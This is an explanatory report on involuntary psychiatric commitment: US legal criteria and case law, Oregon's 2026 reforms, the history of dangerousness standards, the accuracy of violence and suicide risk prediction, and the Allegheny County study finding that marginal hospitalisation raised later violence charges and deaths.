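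Fogal and Schwan's proposal is more transparent than a threshold that moves without explanation. It would force doctors to write "we overrode a partly autonomous refusal because he would otherwise die", which a relative or judge could challenge. But someone who passes a capacity test today can refuse treatment without persuading anyone that the refusal is worth the risk. Under the proposal, anyone below the top level would depend on doctors weighing things in their favour. Fogal and Schwan leave the design of the measure to future work, so nobody can yet say how many patients would fall below that level. They also do not claim to know how the law would treat their approach. A hospital could gain some of this transparency now by separately recording how sure the assessor is that the patient lacks capacity and how bad each possible mistake would be.

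## Proving that a person is dangerous enough to detain

To commit someone as dangerous, an American state usually has to prove that the person has a mental disorder, that the disorder makes physical harm likely, and that nothing short of detention would prevent it. The judge must be quite sure that all three are true, even though the harm itself can be far from certain. Several states have recently made their tests easier to meet, while England and Wales plan to make theirs stricter.

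### What the state must prove

Danger alone is not enough to justify keeping someone in a mental hospital. *Involuntary Civil Commitment* (Rogers, 2023), a report for the US Congress, describes *Foucha v. Louisiana*, a 1992 case about a man who went to a mental hospital after a court found him not guilty of burglary by reason of insanity. He recovered, but a doctor thought he had an untreatable "antisocial personality" and would not certify that he was safe. The US Supreme Court held that Louisiana could not keep him in hospital, because he was no longer mentally ill.

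States differ on which conditions count as a mental disorder. Massachusetts excludes addiction, autism, intellectual disability and brain injury unless the person also has a mental illness (Kealy and Domzalski, *Involuntary Commitment*, 2025). California now includes severe addiction.

The disorder must also cause the danger. In *State v. A. O. P.-R.* (2026), a patient who had attacked others on his ward argued that he was only reacting to being locked up with members of rival gangs. The Oregon Court of Appeals accepted that this might explain some of the assaults. But he had carried out several others without provocation, because voices told him to, so the court upheld his commitment.

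The kind of harm required also depends on who is at risk. Under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2005* (2025), a person can be a danger to others by threatening any physical harm that is more than trivial, but he is a danger to himself only if he risks death or serious and irreversible damage to his health. It makes sense to require more serious harm when the only person at risk is the one making the choice. Because the wording covers only physical harm, it seems to settle whether a risk of psychological harm to someone else could be enough, a question the Court of Appeals had avoided in *State v. C. A. C.* (2024).

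Statutes describe the likelihood of harm in words instead of percentages, and the wording varies by state. Massachusetts requires a "substantial risk" if the evidence is threats or violence, and a "very substantial" risk if the evidence is only that the person's judgment is badly impaired. Maryland requires "a danger to the life or safety" of someone and gives no further criteria.

States also differ on how soon the harm must be likely to happen. Massachusetts courts expect it to be days or weeks away, not months. Oregon law now covers harm "in the near future", even if it is not imminent. The difference matters most for people who have just stopped taking their medication. Open Oregon's *Legal Limits on Civil Commitment*, a textbook chapter, says that most places probably could not commit someone who is well today but will become dangerous in a few weeks.

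Many courts also want evidence of something the person has done or threatened, so they are not relying only on a doctor's forecast. In the 1970s, federal courts disagreed about whether the Constitution requires this. A court in Hawaii struck down part of a statute in *Suzuki v. Alba* because it did not require a recent act, attempt or threat. In *United States ex rel. Mathew v. Nelson* (1978), a court in Illinois upheld a statute with the same omission. Oregon's new law requires that the person "engaged in or threatened" harmful behaviour, but recency is only one factor a judge may consider.

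Finally, the state has to show that no less restrictive alternative would be adequate. In Massachusetts, an alternative doesn't need to remove all the risk, only to bring it below the level that would justify commitment. An outpatient psychiatrist or a relative who will help with the person's care might be enough. In Oregon, the judge must release a person who is willing and able to accept treatment voluntarily and will probably do so.

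This last requirement protects people only if alternatives exist. It goes back to *Lake v. Cameron*, a 1966 case about a woman in a Washington hospital. Rogers writes that a lower court looked for somewhere else for her to live. It found that she needed constant supervision, that there was not enough public money for a nursing home, and that no other community facility was available, so she stayed in hospital.

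### From emergency hold to renewal

Commitment usually begins with an emergency hold, and the judge comes later. Newell (2026), in *Overview of Civil Commitment*, a presentation by a lawyer for Oregon's courts, sets out the steps there:

1. A police officer, a doctor or the director of a local mental health programme places the person on a hold. A magistrate can also order one, or two members of the public can start the process with a sworn notice.
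2. The local mental health programme investigates and reports to the court.
3. The court decides whether there is probable cause to continue, and appoints a lawyer for the person.
4. The programme may offer "diversion", which is intensive treatment in place of a hearing. If the person agrees, the case pauses for 14 days, and sometimes for another 14.
5. Otherwise, the court must hold a hearing within five days of the detention. An examiner assesses the person, and witnesses and medical staff testify.
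6. The judge dismisses the case, releases the person on conditions, orders outpatient treatment, or commits the person for up to 180 days.

Few cases end in commitment. From January to May 2026, Oregon's courts received an average of 666 cases a month, held 51 hearings and ordered 38 commitments. Most of the people involved, if they are detained at all, are therefore detained only on an emergency hold, which requires much less evidence than a commitment.

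Kealy and Domzalski, who defend people against commitment, write that an emergency department in Massachusetts can detain someone for an indefinite period if there is "reason to believe" that serious harm is likely otherwise. A psychiatric facility can then hold the person for three business days before it must seek a court order. Someone who arrives on the Friday before a holiday weekend may wait nearly two weeks to see a judge. The first order can last six months, and the hospital can ask for one-year renewals indefinitely.

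The chance of being held also depends heavily on where a person lives. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026), a review in a forensic psychiatry journal, cites a study of 25 states between 2011 and 2018 in which emergency detentions ranged from 29 per 100,000 people in Connecticut to 966 in Florida. Differences that large probably reflect local practice and record-keeping as well as the wording of the law.

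American procedure resembles a criminal trial more than English procedure does. In England, a patient can be detained without a judge's prior approval. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether people facing commitment have a constitutional right to a lawyer, but many states provide one, and at least 17 offer a jury for long-term commitment.

### Why American law moved to danger

For most of American history, the state could commit people to mental hospitals on the ground that they needed care, with little evidence. In 1860, Elizabeth Packard's husband had her committed under an Illinois law that let husbands do this without real proof of mental illness. After her release, she campaigned for court hearings, and several states introduced them. By the 1960s, lawyers and clinicians were drawing attention to overcrowded hospitals that neglected their patients and held many who did not need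 to be there. New drugs and tight state budgets also made emptying the hospitals more attractive.

The most radical change came from Wisconsin. In October 1971, two police officers picked up Alberta Lessard outside her home in a suburb of Milwaukee and took her to a mental health centre, which detained her. The next year, in *Lessard v. Schmidt*, a federal district court declared her commitment unconstitutional. Under its order, a judge could commit a person only after finding beyond reasonable doubt that they were mentally ill and dangerous, "based at minimum upon a recent act, attempt or threat to do substantial harm". Someone also had to have investigated every available alternative to hospital and found it unsuitable. The Supreme Court twice sent the case back, but the district court reinstated its ruling in 1976.

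Psychiatrists objected almost at once. Treffert (1974), who practised in Wisconsin, complained in *Dying with Their Rights On* that the state could now commit only people who were extremely likely to do immediate harm. He thought the reformers were sincere but that "their zeal may have exceeded their judgment", and wanted a compromise that would protect patients' rights without leaving them untreated.

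The U.S. Supreme Court's best-known ruling on the subject, *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), concerned Kenneth Donaldson, who had a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia. In 1957, a Florida judge committed him to a state hospital at his father's request, and he stayed for nearly 15 years. According to the ruling, he had never been dangerous to anyone, and the hospital gave him only custodial care, which its superintendent called "milieu therapy". A friend from college offered four times to take responsibility for him, and a halfway house offered once. The superintendent refused, at one point saying that he would release Donaldson only to his parents, who were too old and frail to look after him. Donaldson found a job in hotel administration soon after his release.

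A jury awarded Donaldson $38,500. The Supreme Court sent the case back to reconsider whether the superintendent had to pay, but it agreed unanimously that the hospital had violated Donaldson's right to liberty. It held that a state cannot confine a person "without more" if he is not dangerous and can live safely on his own or with willing family or friends.

Lawyers have argued about those two words ever since. *The Pendulum Swings* and Kealy and Domzalski both read the case as allowing states to commit only dangerous people. Linburn (1998), in *Donaldson revisited*, calls this a misreading because the Court addressed indefinite custody, not the requirements for initial commitment. Burnstein, in *Constitutional Law*, reads the ruling as limited to hospitals that provide only custodial care.

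The text supports the narrower reading. The Court wrote that there was "no reason now to decide" whether a state may confine a harmless person in order to treat him. The question did not arise because Donaldson got no treatment. But that doesn't mean a state may confine someone on that basis. Legislatures added dangerousness to their statutes as a criterion after the ruling, and a state that dropped it completely would invite the Court to decide the question.

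Four years later, in *Addington v. Texas*, the Court considered how strong the evidence has to be. Frank Addington had delusions and had repeatedly threatened his mother. Texas wanted to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, as in an ordinary civil lawsuit. Addington wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. The Court chose a standard between the two, "clear and convincing" evidence. It thought commitment took away too much liberty and carried too much stigma for the ordinary civil standard. It also worried that psychiatry was too uncertain for a state ever to prove mental illness beyond reasonable doubt.

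That worry looks exaggerated now. Massachusetts requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and its judges still commit people. Kealy and Domzalski think they do so too readily.

### How sure, and how likely

*Addington* settled how sure a judge must be, which is a separate question from how likely the harm must be. A judge can be very sure that a patient is only fairly likely to hurt someone, just as a weather forecaster can be very sure that there is a 30 percent chance of rain.

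Courts don't attach numbers to these standards, but numbers help show how they work. Suppose "clear and convincing" means the judge must be 75 percent sure. Suppose one state requires violence to be "highly likely", meaning a chance of at least 75 percent, and another requires it to be "reasonably foreseeable", meaning at least 25 percent.

- The first has a long, well-documented history. The judge is almost certain that his chance of violence is 30 percent.
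- The second may have attacked his sister last month, but the witnesses disagree. If he did it, his chance of violence is 90 percent. If he didn't, it is 10 percent. The judge is 60 percent sure that he did it.

The first state can't detain either patient. Its evidence about the first patient is excellent, but it shows too low a risk. The second state can detain the first patient but not the second, because 60 percent certainty isn't enough.

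This result is strange because the second patient's overall chance of violence is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.1), or 58 percent, almost twice the first patient's. If the only aim were to prevent violence, the second state would be detaining the wrong man. The best defence of the rule is that people should not lose their liberty over something they may not have done. The rule also gives the state a reason to find out what happened to the sister.

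The distinction also helps explain how legislatures have widened the criteria for commitment. They can't lower the standard of proof below "clear and convincing", because *Addington* fixed that as the minimum. But the Supreme Court has never said how likely or how soon the harm must be, so states have room to change those parts of the test. Oregon's reform kept "clear and convincing" and changed the wording about likelihood and time.

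Before 2026, Oregon's test required both strong proof and a high likelihood of harm. In *State v. K. J. Y.* (2026), which applied the old law, the Court of Appeals said that a judge had to find it "highly probable" that the person was dangerous. Being dangerous to others meant being "highly likely" to commit violence if released.

### What counted as "highly likely"

In 2026, the Oregon Court of Appeals decided several cases about people committed under the old law. In *State v. C. R. O.* (2026), a man with schizophrenia had stopped taking his medication and threatened to get a gun and kill his mother. A judge committed him for up to 180 days. He appealed, arguing that the state had proved neither that he was dangerous nor that his illness caused the threats.

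Nobody disputed his diagnosis. The evidence that his illness caused the danger was that he had also stopped his medication in 2015 and 2019, and both times he had threatened to kill his parents and punched his father in the face. The evidence that it would happen again was that he refused medication in the hospital and said he would not take it after he left. His parents did not know whether he could get a gun. He had improved somewhat in the hospital, but in a controlled environment and away from his parents.

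The court upheld the commitment, citing an earlier Oregon decision that if a person with a mental disorder has both threatened others and committed overt violence in the past, "the clear and convincing evidence standard is met". This shortcut conflates the two questions, because reliable evidence can prove beyond any doubt that past threats and assaults happened without showing how likely another one is. The earlier episodes in this case are good evidence that the patient becomes violent when he stops his medication, but they were about four years apart, so they are weaker evidence of how soon. The judge's conclusion was still reasonable, since the patient had already stopped his medication and his latest threat was specific.

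An appeal court looks at the evidence in the light most favourable to the judge's decision and asks whether a rational judge could have reached that decision, not whether the court would have committed the person itself. That makes the cases the state lost especially informative.

In *C. A. C.*, a man with bipolar disorder told his former wife that it was "only a matter of time before I murder you". He had punched walls beside her but had never hit her. By the time of the hearing, the threat was two months old, and nobody had shown that it was related to his illness. The court reversed his commitment because a threat justifies commitment only if it comes with an act towards carrying it out, or with other circumstances that make violence highly likely.

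*State v. J. W. B.* (2021) is harder to accept. The man believed that God was telling him to be violent. He stood outside his flat with a large kitchen knife over his head, shouting at teenagers 30 to 40 feet away, and later threatened to gouge out another patient's eye with a pen. He didn't want antipsychotic medication. The court still reversed, mainly because he had not recently hurt anyone, apart from struggling against hospital staff. One judge agreed that precedent required this, but suggested that the courts' idea of "dangerous" might no longer match what the legislature meant.

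A single act can be enough if the person is likely to repeat it. In *State v. A. J. S.* (2026), a man fired his pistol at something he perceived coming through his door, and a bullet ended up in the flat next door. His doctor said that he did not realise he was ill and would "do it again". In *K. J. Y.*, a man with bipolar disorder had endangered bystanders and police officers while driving. He could not discuss what had happened and had no insight into his disorder. The court upheld both commitments. In each case, one incident was enough to predict another because the man did not recognise his illness. Capacity assessors test a similar ability, which they call appreciation.

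By contrast, the woman in *State v. T. T.* (2026) had walked across a busy road while talking to a police officer, and several cars slowed or stopped for her. The trial judge called the case "tough" but thought she was a danger to herself, partly because she had once walked on train tracks. The Court of Appeals watched the video and reversed because she had looked both ways and waited for a gap in the traffic, and the risk of serious injury was speculative.

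On this record, an Oregon court might well have released a man who calmly announced that he would attack his brother-in-law, if he had never hurt anyone and had taken no step towards the attack. The state would have needed some other evidence that he meant it.

### Grave disability

Many people whom hospitals want to detain have not threatened or attacked anyone, but are not eating or are sleeping outside in the cold. Most states can commit people who cannot meet their basic needs because of a mental disorder, which many states call grave disability. Until recently, California defined these needs as food, clothing and shelter. North Carolina's broader definition mentions "daily responsibilities and social relations", but also requires a reasonable probability of serious physical debilitation in the near future.

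Oregon's old test was whether the person could survive safely. In *State v. K. C. W.* (2026), a woman's flat was full of rubbish, she was not cleaning up after her two cats, and her landlord was evicting her. An investigator called her "quite thin", but she weighed 134 pounds, about normal for her, and no witness explained how the state of the flat would cause her serious physical harm. The Court of Appeals reversed her commitment and noted that homelessness alone is not a sufficient ground. It expressed no opinion on the outcome under the new law.

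Courts have often treated grave disability as a form of danger to oneself. This fits *Donaldson* well, because the ruling protects people who are "capable of surviving safely in freedom", and someone who is starving is not. It is less clear whether a state could commit a person who lives in squalor and misery but whose life is not at risk. Open Oregon suggests that it may take another Supreme Court case to settle this.

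### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The table shows the main recent changes to detention criteria.

| Place | What changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 43 | Grave disability covers severe addiction, and inability to secure personal safety or necessary medical care | Passed in 2023; counties could wait until January 2026 to apply it |
| New York | A "substantial risk of harm" may include inability to meet needs for food, shelter or medical care | Passed in 2025 |
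| Oregon, House Bill 2005 | Harm must be "reasonably foreseeable" in the near future, even if not imminent | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| United States, executive order | Urges states to expand commitment | Signed July 24, 2025; does not itself change any state's criteria |
| England and Wales, Mental Health Act 2025 | Detention requires that "serious harm may be caused" | Passed in 2025; new criteria not yet in force |

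New York's 2025 amendments partly clarify powers that were already in state law. In 2022, New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, relied on those powers when he told police and outreach workers to take people for a psychiatric evaluation if they seemed mentally ill and unable to meet their basic needs, even if they had done nothing dangerous recently. When the state's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the amendments, she pointed to violent incidents on the subway, which is an odd reason for a rule about people who can't feed or house themselves.

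Oregon's law also changes less than it may seem to, because its separate ground of "chronic mental disorder" is almost the same as a provision in the old statute. This ground covers people whom the state has placed in hospital twice in three years and who are deteriorating in the same way again. The more important changes are to the wording about time and likelihood, and to what a judge may consider, which now expressly includes past patterns of deterioration and the person's insight into the illness. The law also lets courts ask what will happen to people in jail after their release, where courts had tended to assume that prisoners' basic needs were being met.

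KC LeDell, an adviser to Oregon's governor, told lawmakers that the old law required a judge to expect harm "within minutes or hours", according to the health news site The Lund Report. The Court of Appeals' published test was looser, referring to harm in the near future. But LeDell may have been right about how police and hospitals understood the law, and they decide which cases reach a court.

The executive order has had more attention than its legal effect deserves, because commitment criteria are mostly a matter for the states. The president can encourage legislatures to change them but can't change them directly. Kealy and Domzalski worry more about the order's aims, which include placing homeless people with mental illness in long-term institutions and overturning court decisions that protect them.

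### The argument over wider criteria

Supporters of wider criteria argue that narrow ones make families wait for a disaster. The Lund Report describes a couple who watched their son become paranoid and disoriented. They called a crisis team and pleaded with the police, who said they could not legally act. "You should not have to kill your mom to get mental health treatment," one man told lawmakers.

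Open Oregon adds that treating people at the first signs of relapse might take less time than treating them when they are deeply psychotic. It also argues that if people can get help only by becoming dangerous, the law itself further encourages the public to associate mental illness with danger. The first argument is persuasive for someone like the man in *C. R. O.*, whose family had seen the same thing happen twice before. It is much weaker for a person with no such history, because nobody knows whether they will get worse.

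Critics reply that words like "reasonably foreseeable" leave too much to the judge. Kealy and Domzalski think this is already a problem under the stricter Massachusetts test. They say courts often commit people just for being ill, and that ward staff record anger or disagreement as symptoms, and the hospital then uses those records as evidence. They also warn forced treatment can put people off seeking help later. As defence lawyers, they see the cases that go badly for patients, but the hospital does write most of the evidence, and the patient has little time to answer it.

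California's "necessary medical care" criterion is even vaguer. Many people without a mental disorder neglect their diabetes or refuse an operation, and the law does not intervene. The state must show that a person neglects or refuses care because of a mental disorder, and the disorder's effect can be very hard to distinguish from ordinary stubbornness.

The other main objection is that states are short of treatment rather than legal powers. Axios' *Oregon law and Trump order aim to expand forced psychiatric care* (2025) reports critics' fears that more commitments will overwhelm a system that is already broken. The best evidence for this objection comes from California, where the state auditor examined commitment in three counties in 2020 and found no reason to widen the criteria. People whom courts had committed waited an average of 345 days for a state hospital bed. Only 9 percent of patients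 who had been through five or more short holds were in the intensive outpatient programmes meant for them. The legislature nevertheless widened the criteria in 2023.

These findings mean that a new law will achieve little by itself. A patient who meets the wider test and then waits in an emergency department has lost his liberty and got very little in return, which is uncomfortably close to what happened to Donaldson. The findings don't show that narrow criteria are harmless, though, since an auditor can't easily count the people whom nobody tried to commit.

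Oregon has not had a large increase in commitments so far. They averaged 38 a month in early 2026, up from 30 in 2025 but almost the same as the 37 in 2022. May had 51, the most in any month since at least the start of 2024, so the full effect may still be to come. The state will have to find somewhere to put these patients. According to House Bill 2005, Oregon's state hospital has few beds for them because it is filling up with criminal defendants who are too ill to stand trial.

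## Predicting harm, and what detention achieves

Clinicians can identify groups of psychiatric patients who are more likely than others to become violent or die by suicide, but most people in those groups will do neither. It is also unclear how often detention prevents these harms. In a large study from Pennsylvania, patients whom some doctors would have detained and others would have sent home did worse if they were detained.

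### The Baxstrom transfers

In 1966, a US Supreme Court ruling gave researchers an accidental test of psychiatrists' predictions. Johnnie Baxstrom was serving a prison sentence for assault in New York when the state moved him to Dannemora, a mental hospital run by its prison department. His sentence ended in December 1961, but the hospital kept him because psychiatrists thought he was too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold*, the Court held that the state had denied him equal protection of the law, partly because it had not given him the jury trial that state law allowed other people facing commitment. A jury then decided he did not need to be in hospital. He left in May 1966 and died during epileptic seizures the next month.

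After the ruling, New York moved 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary mental hospitals, whose staff were afraid of them. Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* reports that over the next four years, about 20 percent of the patients had some record of assault, and only 26 of the 967 went back to a secure hospital. Steadman's team also closely studied a sample that included 121 patients who had returned to the community. In an average of 28.5 months there, 21 were arrested and nine were convicted of a crime.

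These patients were not typical. Their average age was 47 and they had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, so many were probably past their most violent years. In 1970 half were still in hospital, where staff could prevent some assaults. Steadman warned that newly admitted patients were much younger, and he did not conclude that the secure hospitals should close.

The psychiatrists' judgement did have some value. In the two years before the ruling, they had approved 359 other patients for transfer, and only 6 percent of those had a recorded assault in the following four years. The patients they held back were about three times as likely to have one, although they were also younger. The psychiatrists may have ranked the patients roughly correctly but set the threshold for release much too high, since about 80 percent of the people they held back had no recorded assault.

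Steadman's team could not predict much better with hindsight. The patients who went back to secure hospitals were younger than the rest and had more serious criminal records. But more than 90 percent of the patients with the most serious records never went back.

### Violence after ordinary admissions

The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study followed patients for a year after they were discharged from ordinary psychiatric units. According to the University of Virginia School of Law's *MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Data*, researchers enrolled 1,136 patients aged 18 to 40 in Pittsburgh, Kansas City and Worcester, Massachusetts, between 1992 and 1995. They interviewed each patient every ten weeks. They also interviewed someone who knew the patient well, usually a relative, and checked arrest and hospital records. The study counted as violence any assault that caused injury, sexual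 assault, assault with a weapon, or threat made with a weapon in hand.

The results appear in an article by Torrey, Stanley and colleagues, in which two critics of the study debate members of its research team. Of 951 patients followed after discharge, 262 (27.5 percent) committed at least one violent act over an average of 41 weeks. About half of the 608 incidents involved hitting, kicking or similar acts, and about a quarter involved a weapon. Three patients killed six people between them. Relatives were the victims in 51 percent of incidents, friends and acquaintances in 35 percent, and strangers in 14 percent.

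*Violence by people discharged from acute psychiatric inpatient facilities* compares patients with 519 people interviewed from the same Pittsburgh neighbourhoods. It reports no significant difference in violence between patients and neighbours when neither group had symptoms of substance abuse. Substance abuse made violence more common in both groups, and more of the patients had symptoms of it. Patients as a whole were a higher risk than their neighbours, but drugs and alcohol seemed to explain much of the difference.

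The critics objected that these were some of the most violent parts of the city. For example, 23 percent of the people in the Pittsburgh comparison lived in a part of the Hill District that had less than 4 percent of the city's residents. The researchers replied that comparing poor patients with wealthier people would have confused the effects of illness with those of the neighbourhood. They are right if the question is whether mental illness itself makes people violent, but a court has to judge how likely a particular patient is to hurt someone where he lives.

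The critics' other, more serious objection is that nearly 44 percent of eligible patients with schizophrenia refused to take part. They argued that people who are paranoid or don't believe they are ill are especially likely to refuse, and are also more violent than average. The researchers answered that other biases in the sample ran in the opposite direction and that nobody could calculate the overall effect. That is fair, but patients who deny being ill and refuse to cooperate are also the most likely to face a commitment hearing, so the study is least informative about the people whose risk courts most need to predict.

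### Three ways to assess risk

A clinician using unaided judgement to predict violence talks to the patient, reads the notes and forms an opinion. Since the late 1980s, most formal assessments have used structured tools instead, because several studies found little evidence that unaided judgement worked. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) describe two kinds of tool in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*.

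With an **actuarial tool**, such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, the assessor scores a fixed list of factors, and a formula converts the scores into the probability that the person will be violent within a set period. In **structured judgement**, the assessor also considers a fixed list but then decides whether the person's risk is low, moderate or high. The best-known example is the HCR-20, which covers the patient's history, current clinical state and future risk management.

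An assessor's fear or sympathy can't change the result of a formula. But a formula may leave out the most important fact about a patient, such as that he has just threatened to attack his brother-in-law when he gets home. Structured judgement lets the assessor consider that fact, but it also lets the assessor's prejudices affect the result. Fazel and colleagues found no evidence that either kind of tool predicted better than the other.

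Their review covered 73 samples with a total of 24,847 people, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients. For tools designed to predict violence, they counted a rating of moderate or high risk as a prediction that the person would be violent. The tools flagged 92 percent of the people who went on to be violent (the sensitivity). They rated only 36 percent of the people who were not violent as low risk (the specificity) and flagged the other 64 percent. In the typical sample, 41 percent of the people flagged went on to be violent (the positive predictive value).

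The 41 percent figure should be compared with the median base rate, the share of the whole group who became violent, which was 32 percent. A flagged person would therefore be only slightly more likely to be violent than someone picked at random. Among 1,000 such people, by the review's figures, the tools would flag about 294 of the 320 who became violent and 435 of the 680 who did not, or nearly three-quarters of the whole group.

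The tools were better at identifying people who would not be violent. In the typical sample, 91 percent of those rated low risk were not violent. The tools are therefore more useful for deciding whom to release than whom to detain, but Fazel and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support using them alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

Newer research is not much more encouraging. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who becomes violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average AUC for violent reoffending ranged from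 0.64 to 0.72, depending on the tool. Discouragingly for patients, the part of the HCR-20 that covers only their history, which they can't change even if they get better, did at least as well as the whole tool, though the figures come from different sets of studies.

Ogonah and colleagues judged that 49 of the 50 studies had a high risk of bias. Only one study reported calibration, which is whether, for example, about 20 percent of people given a 20 percent risk become violent. This is a serious gap for commitment law, because a judge has to decide whether harm is likely enough, and a tool can rank patients well while getting all their probabilities wrong. The time periods also differ, since the samples that Fazel and colleagues reviewed were followed for about four years on average, while Massachusetts courts consider the next few days or weeks.

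### What the base rate does

Even a much better tool would make many mistakes when violence is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people will be violent, and that a tool has 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity.

- It correctly flags 80 percent of the 50 violent people, which is 40, and misses 10.
- It wrongly flags 20 percent of the 950 others, which is 190.
- It flags 230 people in total, so its positive predictive value is 40 ÷ 230, or about 17 percent.

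More than four out of five people flagged would not have been violent. In general, if b is the base rate,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × b) ÷ [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)].

The table applies the same tool to groups of 1,000 people with different base rates.

| Base rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
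| 1% | 8 | 198 | 2 | 4% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 10 | 17% |
| 13% | 104 | 174 | 26 | 37% |
| 27.5% | 220 | 145 | 55 | 60% |

The last two base rates come from real studies. *The social-environmental context of violent behavior* (2002) reports that 13 percent of 802 adults treated for severe mental illness in four American states committed a serious assault within a year. The 27.5 percent comes from the MacArthur study. Ogonah and colleagues cite a violent reoffending rate of about 4 percent a year among people who have left secure hospitals. This rate is probably lower because most research on secure hospitals counts only new charges or convictions, while the MacArthur researchers also asked patients and their families. The accuracy of a prediction therefore depends partly on how thoroughly researchers look for violence.

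Under the illustrative commitment standards used earlier, a 17 percent chance of violence would not meet even the "reasonably foreseeable" threshold of 25 percent. At a base rate of 5 percent, a tool with 80 percent sensitivity would need a specificity of about 98.6 percent for a flag alone to indicate a 75 percent chance of violence. None of the violence tools in these reviews comes close. The problem is worse in a general population, such as the users of a chatbot, because the base rate is much lower.

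One objection is that courts don't screen people at random. Someone like the man in Oregon who had twice become violent after stopping his medication belongs to a group with a much higher base rate of violence than psychiatric patients in general. But wider commitment criteria are most likely to bring in people with no such record.

### Predicting suicide

Suicide is harder to predict than violence because it is rarer. Large, Kaneson and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients*, combined 37 studies that sorted patients into higher and lower risk groups. Over an average of 63 months, 5.5 percent of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9 percent of the others. The relative difference is large, but about 17 out of 18 high-risk patients did not die by suicide in that time. The sensitivity was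 56 percent, so assessors had rated 44 percent of the patients who died by suicide as lower risk. Newer studies did no better than older ones.

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records and concluded that the algorithms were no better than traditional risk scales. The algorithms had a specificity of 91 to 95 percent, but their positive predictive value was only 6 to 17 percent.

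Some studies' results look far better because of how researchers chose the patients. In one study of 600 children in emergency departments, 47 percent had harmed themselves, and an algorithm had a positive predictive value of 90 percent for self-harm. In a group where 1.5 percent had harmed themselves, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 14 percent.

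Spittal and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a positive result multiplied a person's odds of the outcome by ten, which is slightly better than the average algorithm in their review. Among people who had just left hospital after harming themselves, 17 percent of those flagged would die by suicide within a year. In the general population the figure would be 0.1 percent. The algorithm would be much better at predicting repeated self-harm, with 66 percent of those flagged harming themselves again, because 16 percent of all people treated for self-harm do so within a year.

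They recommend that hospitals stop using risk categories to decide who gets help after self-harm, and instead offer every patient a needs assessment, treatment for the risk factors that can change, and proper aftercare. This makes sense for voluntary care, since hardly anyone is worse off for getting a follow-up appointment they didn't need. But doctors can't use it to decide whom to detain, because nobody thinks hospitals should detain everyone who has harmed themselves.

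### Involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County

If a tool flags 230 people and 40 of them would be violent, a hospital has to detain nearly six people to stop one from hurting somebody, even assuming that detention prevents the violence.

It is difficult to find out what detention achieves. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* explains that researchers can't ethically detain patients at random, and that comparing detained patients with released ones is misleading because the two groups already differed. If the detained patients do worse, it may only be because doctors correctly detained the sickest.

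Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, avoided this problem in their study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone arrives at an emergency department there for a commitment evaluation, the next free doctor normally takes the case. Doctors near the lenient end of the range hospitalised 64 percent of the people they evaluated, and those near the strict end hospitalised 93 percent. The researchers compared patients who came to the same hospital at similar times, so whether they saw a lenient or a strict doctor was largely a matter of luck.

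Suppose lenient doctors hospitalise 640 of their 1,000 patients, and strict doctors hospitalise 930 of 1,000 similar patients. If the doctors affect patients only by deciding whether to hospitalise them, any later difference between the groups must come from the extra 290 patients. The study's results imply that the strict doctors' group would have seven or eight more people charged with a violent crime within three months, and about three more deaths by suicide or overdose. Dividing these differences by 290 gives the average effect per extra patient.

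The researchers used 16,630 first-time evaluations of adults under 65, from 2014 to 2023, and estimated that about 43 percent were "judgment call" cases, in which some doctors would hospitalise the person and others would not. The table shows what happened to this group in the three months after evaluation.

| | If not hospitalised | Estimated effect of hospitalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | +2.6 percentage points |
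| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | +1.0 percentage points |

Hospitalisation therefore nearly doubled both risks. All these people had worried somebody enough to be taken to an emergency department, yet the first column shows that few of them would have been charged with violence or died in the next three months if they had gone home. Charges miss a lot of violence, especially within families.

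The study is less clear about why hospitalisation did harm. Losing work may be part of the reason. More than half of the people evaluated had worked in the previous year, and hospitalisation reduced earnings by an average of $1,128 in the following quarter. It also made people who had not recently used a homeless shelter more likely to need one. Emanuel and colleagues found no sign that hospitalisation led to more outpatient care, and little evidence that patients were overdosing because they had lost their tolerance to drugs in hospital.

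### How far to trust the result

The method depends on two main assumptions: that patients see strict or lenient doctors by chance, and that the doctor affects outcomes only through the decision to hospitalise. In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, deBoer finds neither convincing. The first has reasonable support, because patients' recorded characteristics did not predict how strict their doctor would be. The second cannot be tested directly. It is more plausible because different doctors take over once a patient is admitted, but a doctor who sends more people home may also be better at calming them down or finding a relative to stay with them. Some of the apparent harm from hospitalisation would then be due to differences in the doctors' skill.

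Even if both assumptions hold, the result doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would hospitalise. Someone who arrives with a knife and a plan to use it may well be safer in hospital, and so may his family. Allegheny County also hospitalises a lot of people, 78 percent of those in the study. Emanuel and colleagues think doctors there became more cautious after a mentally ill man shot two people dead at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. In a county that hospitalised fewer people, the borderline patients would probably be more seriously ill and might benefit from being hospitalised.

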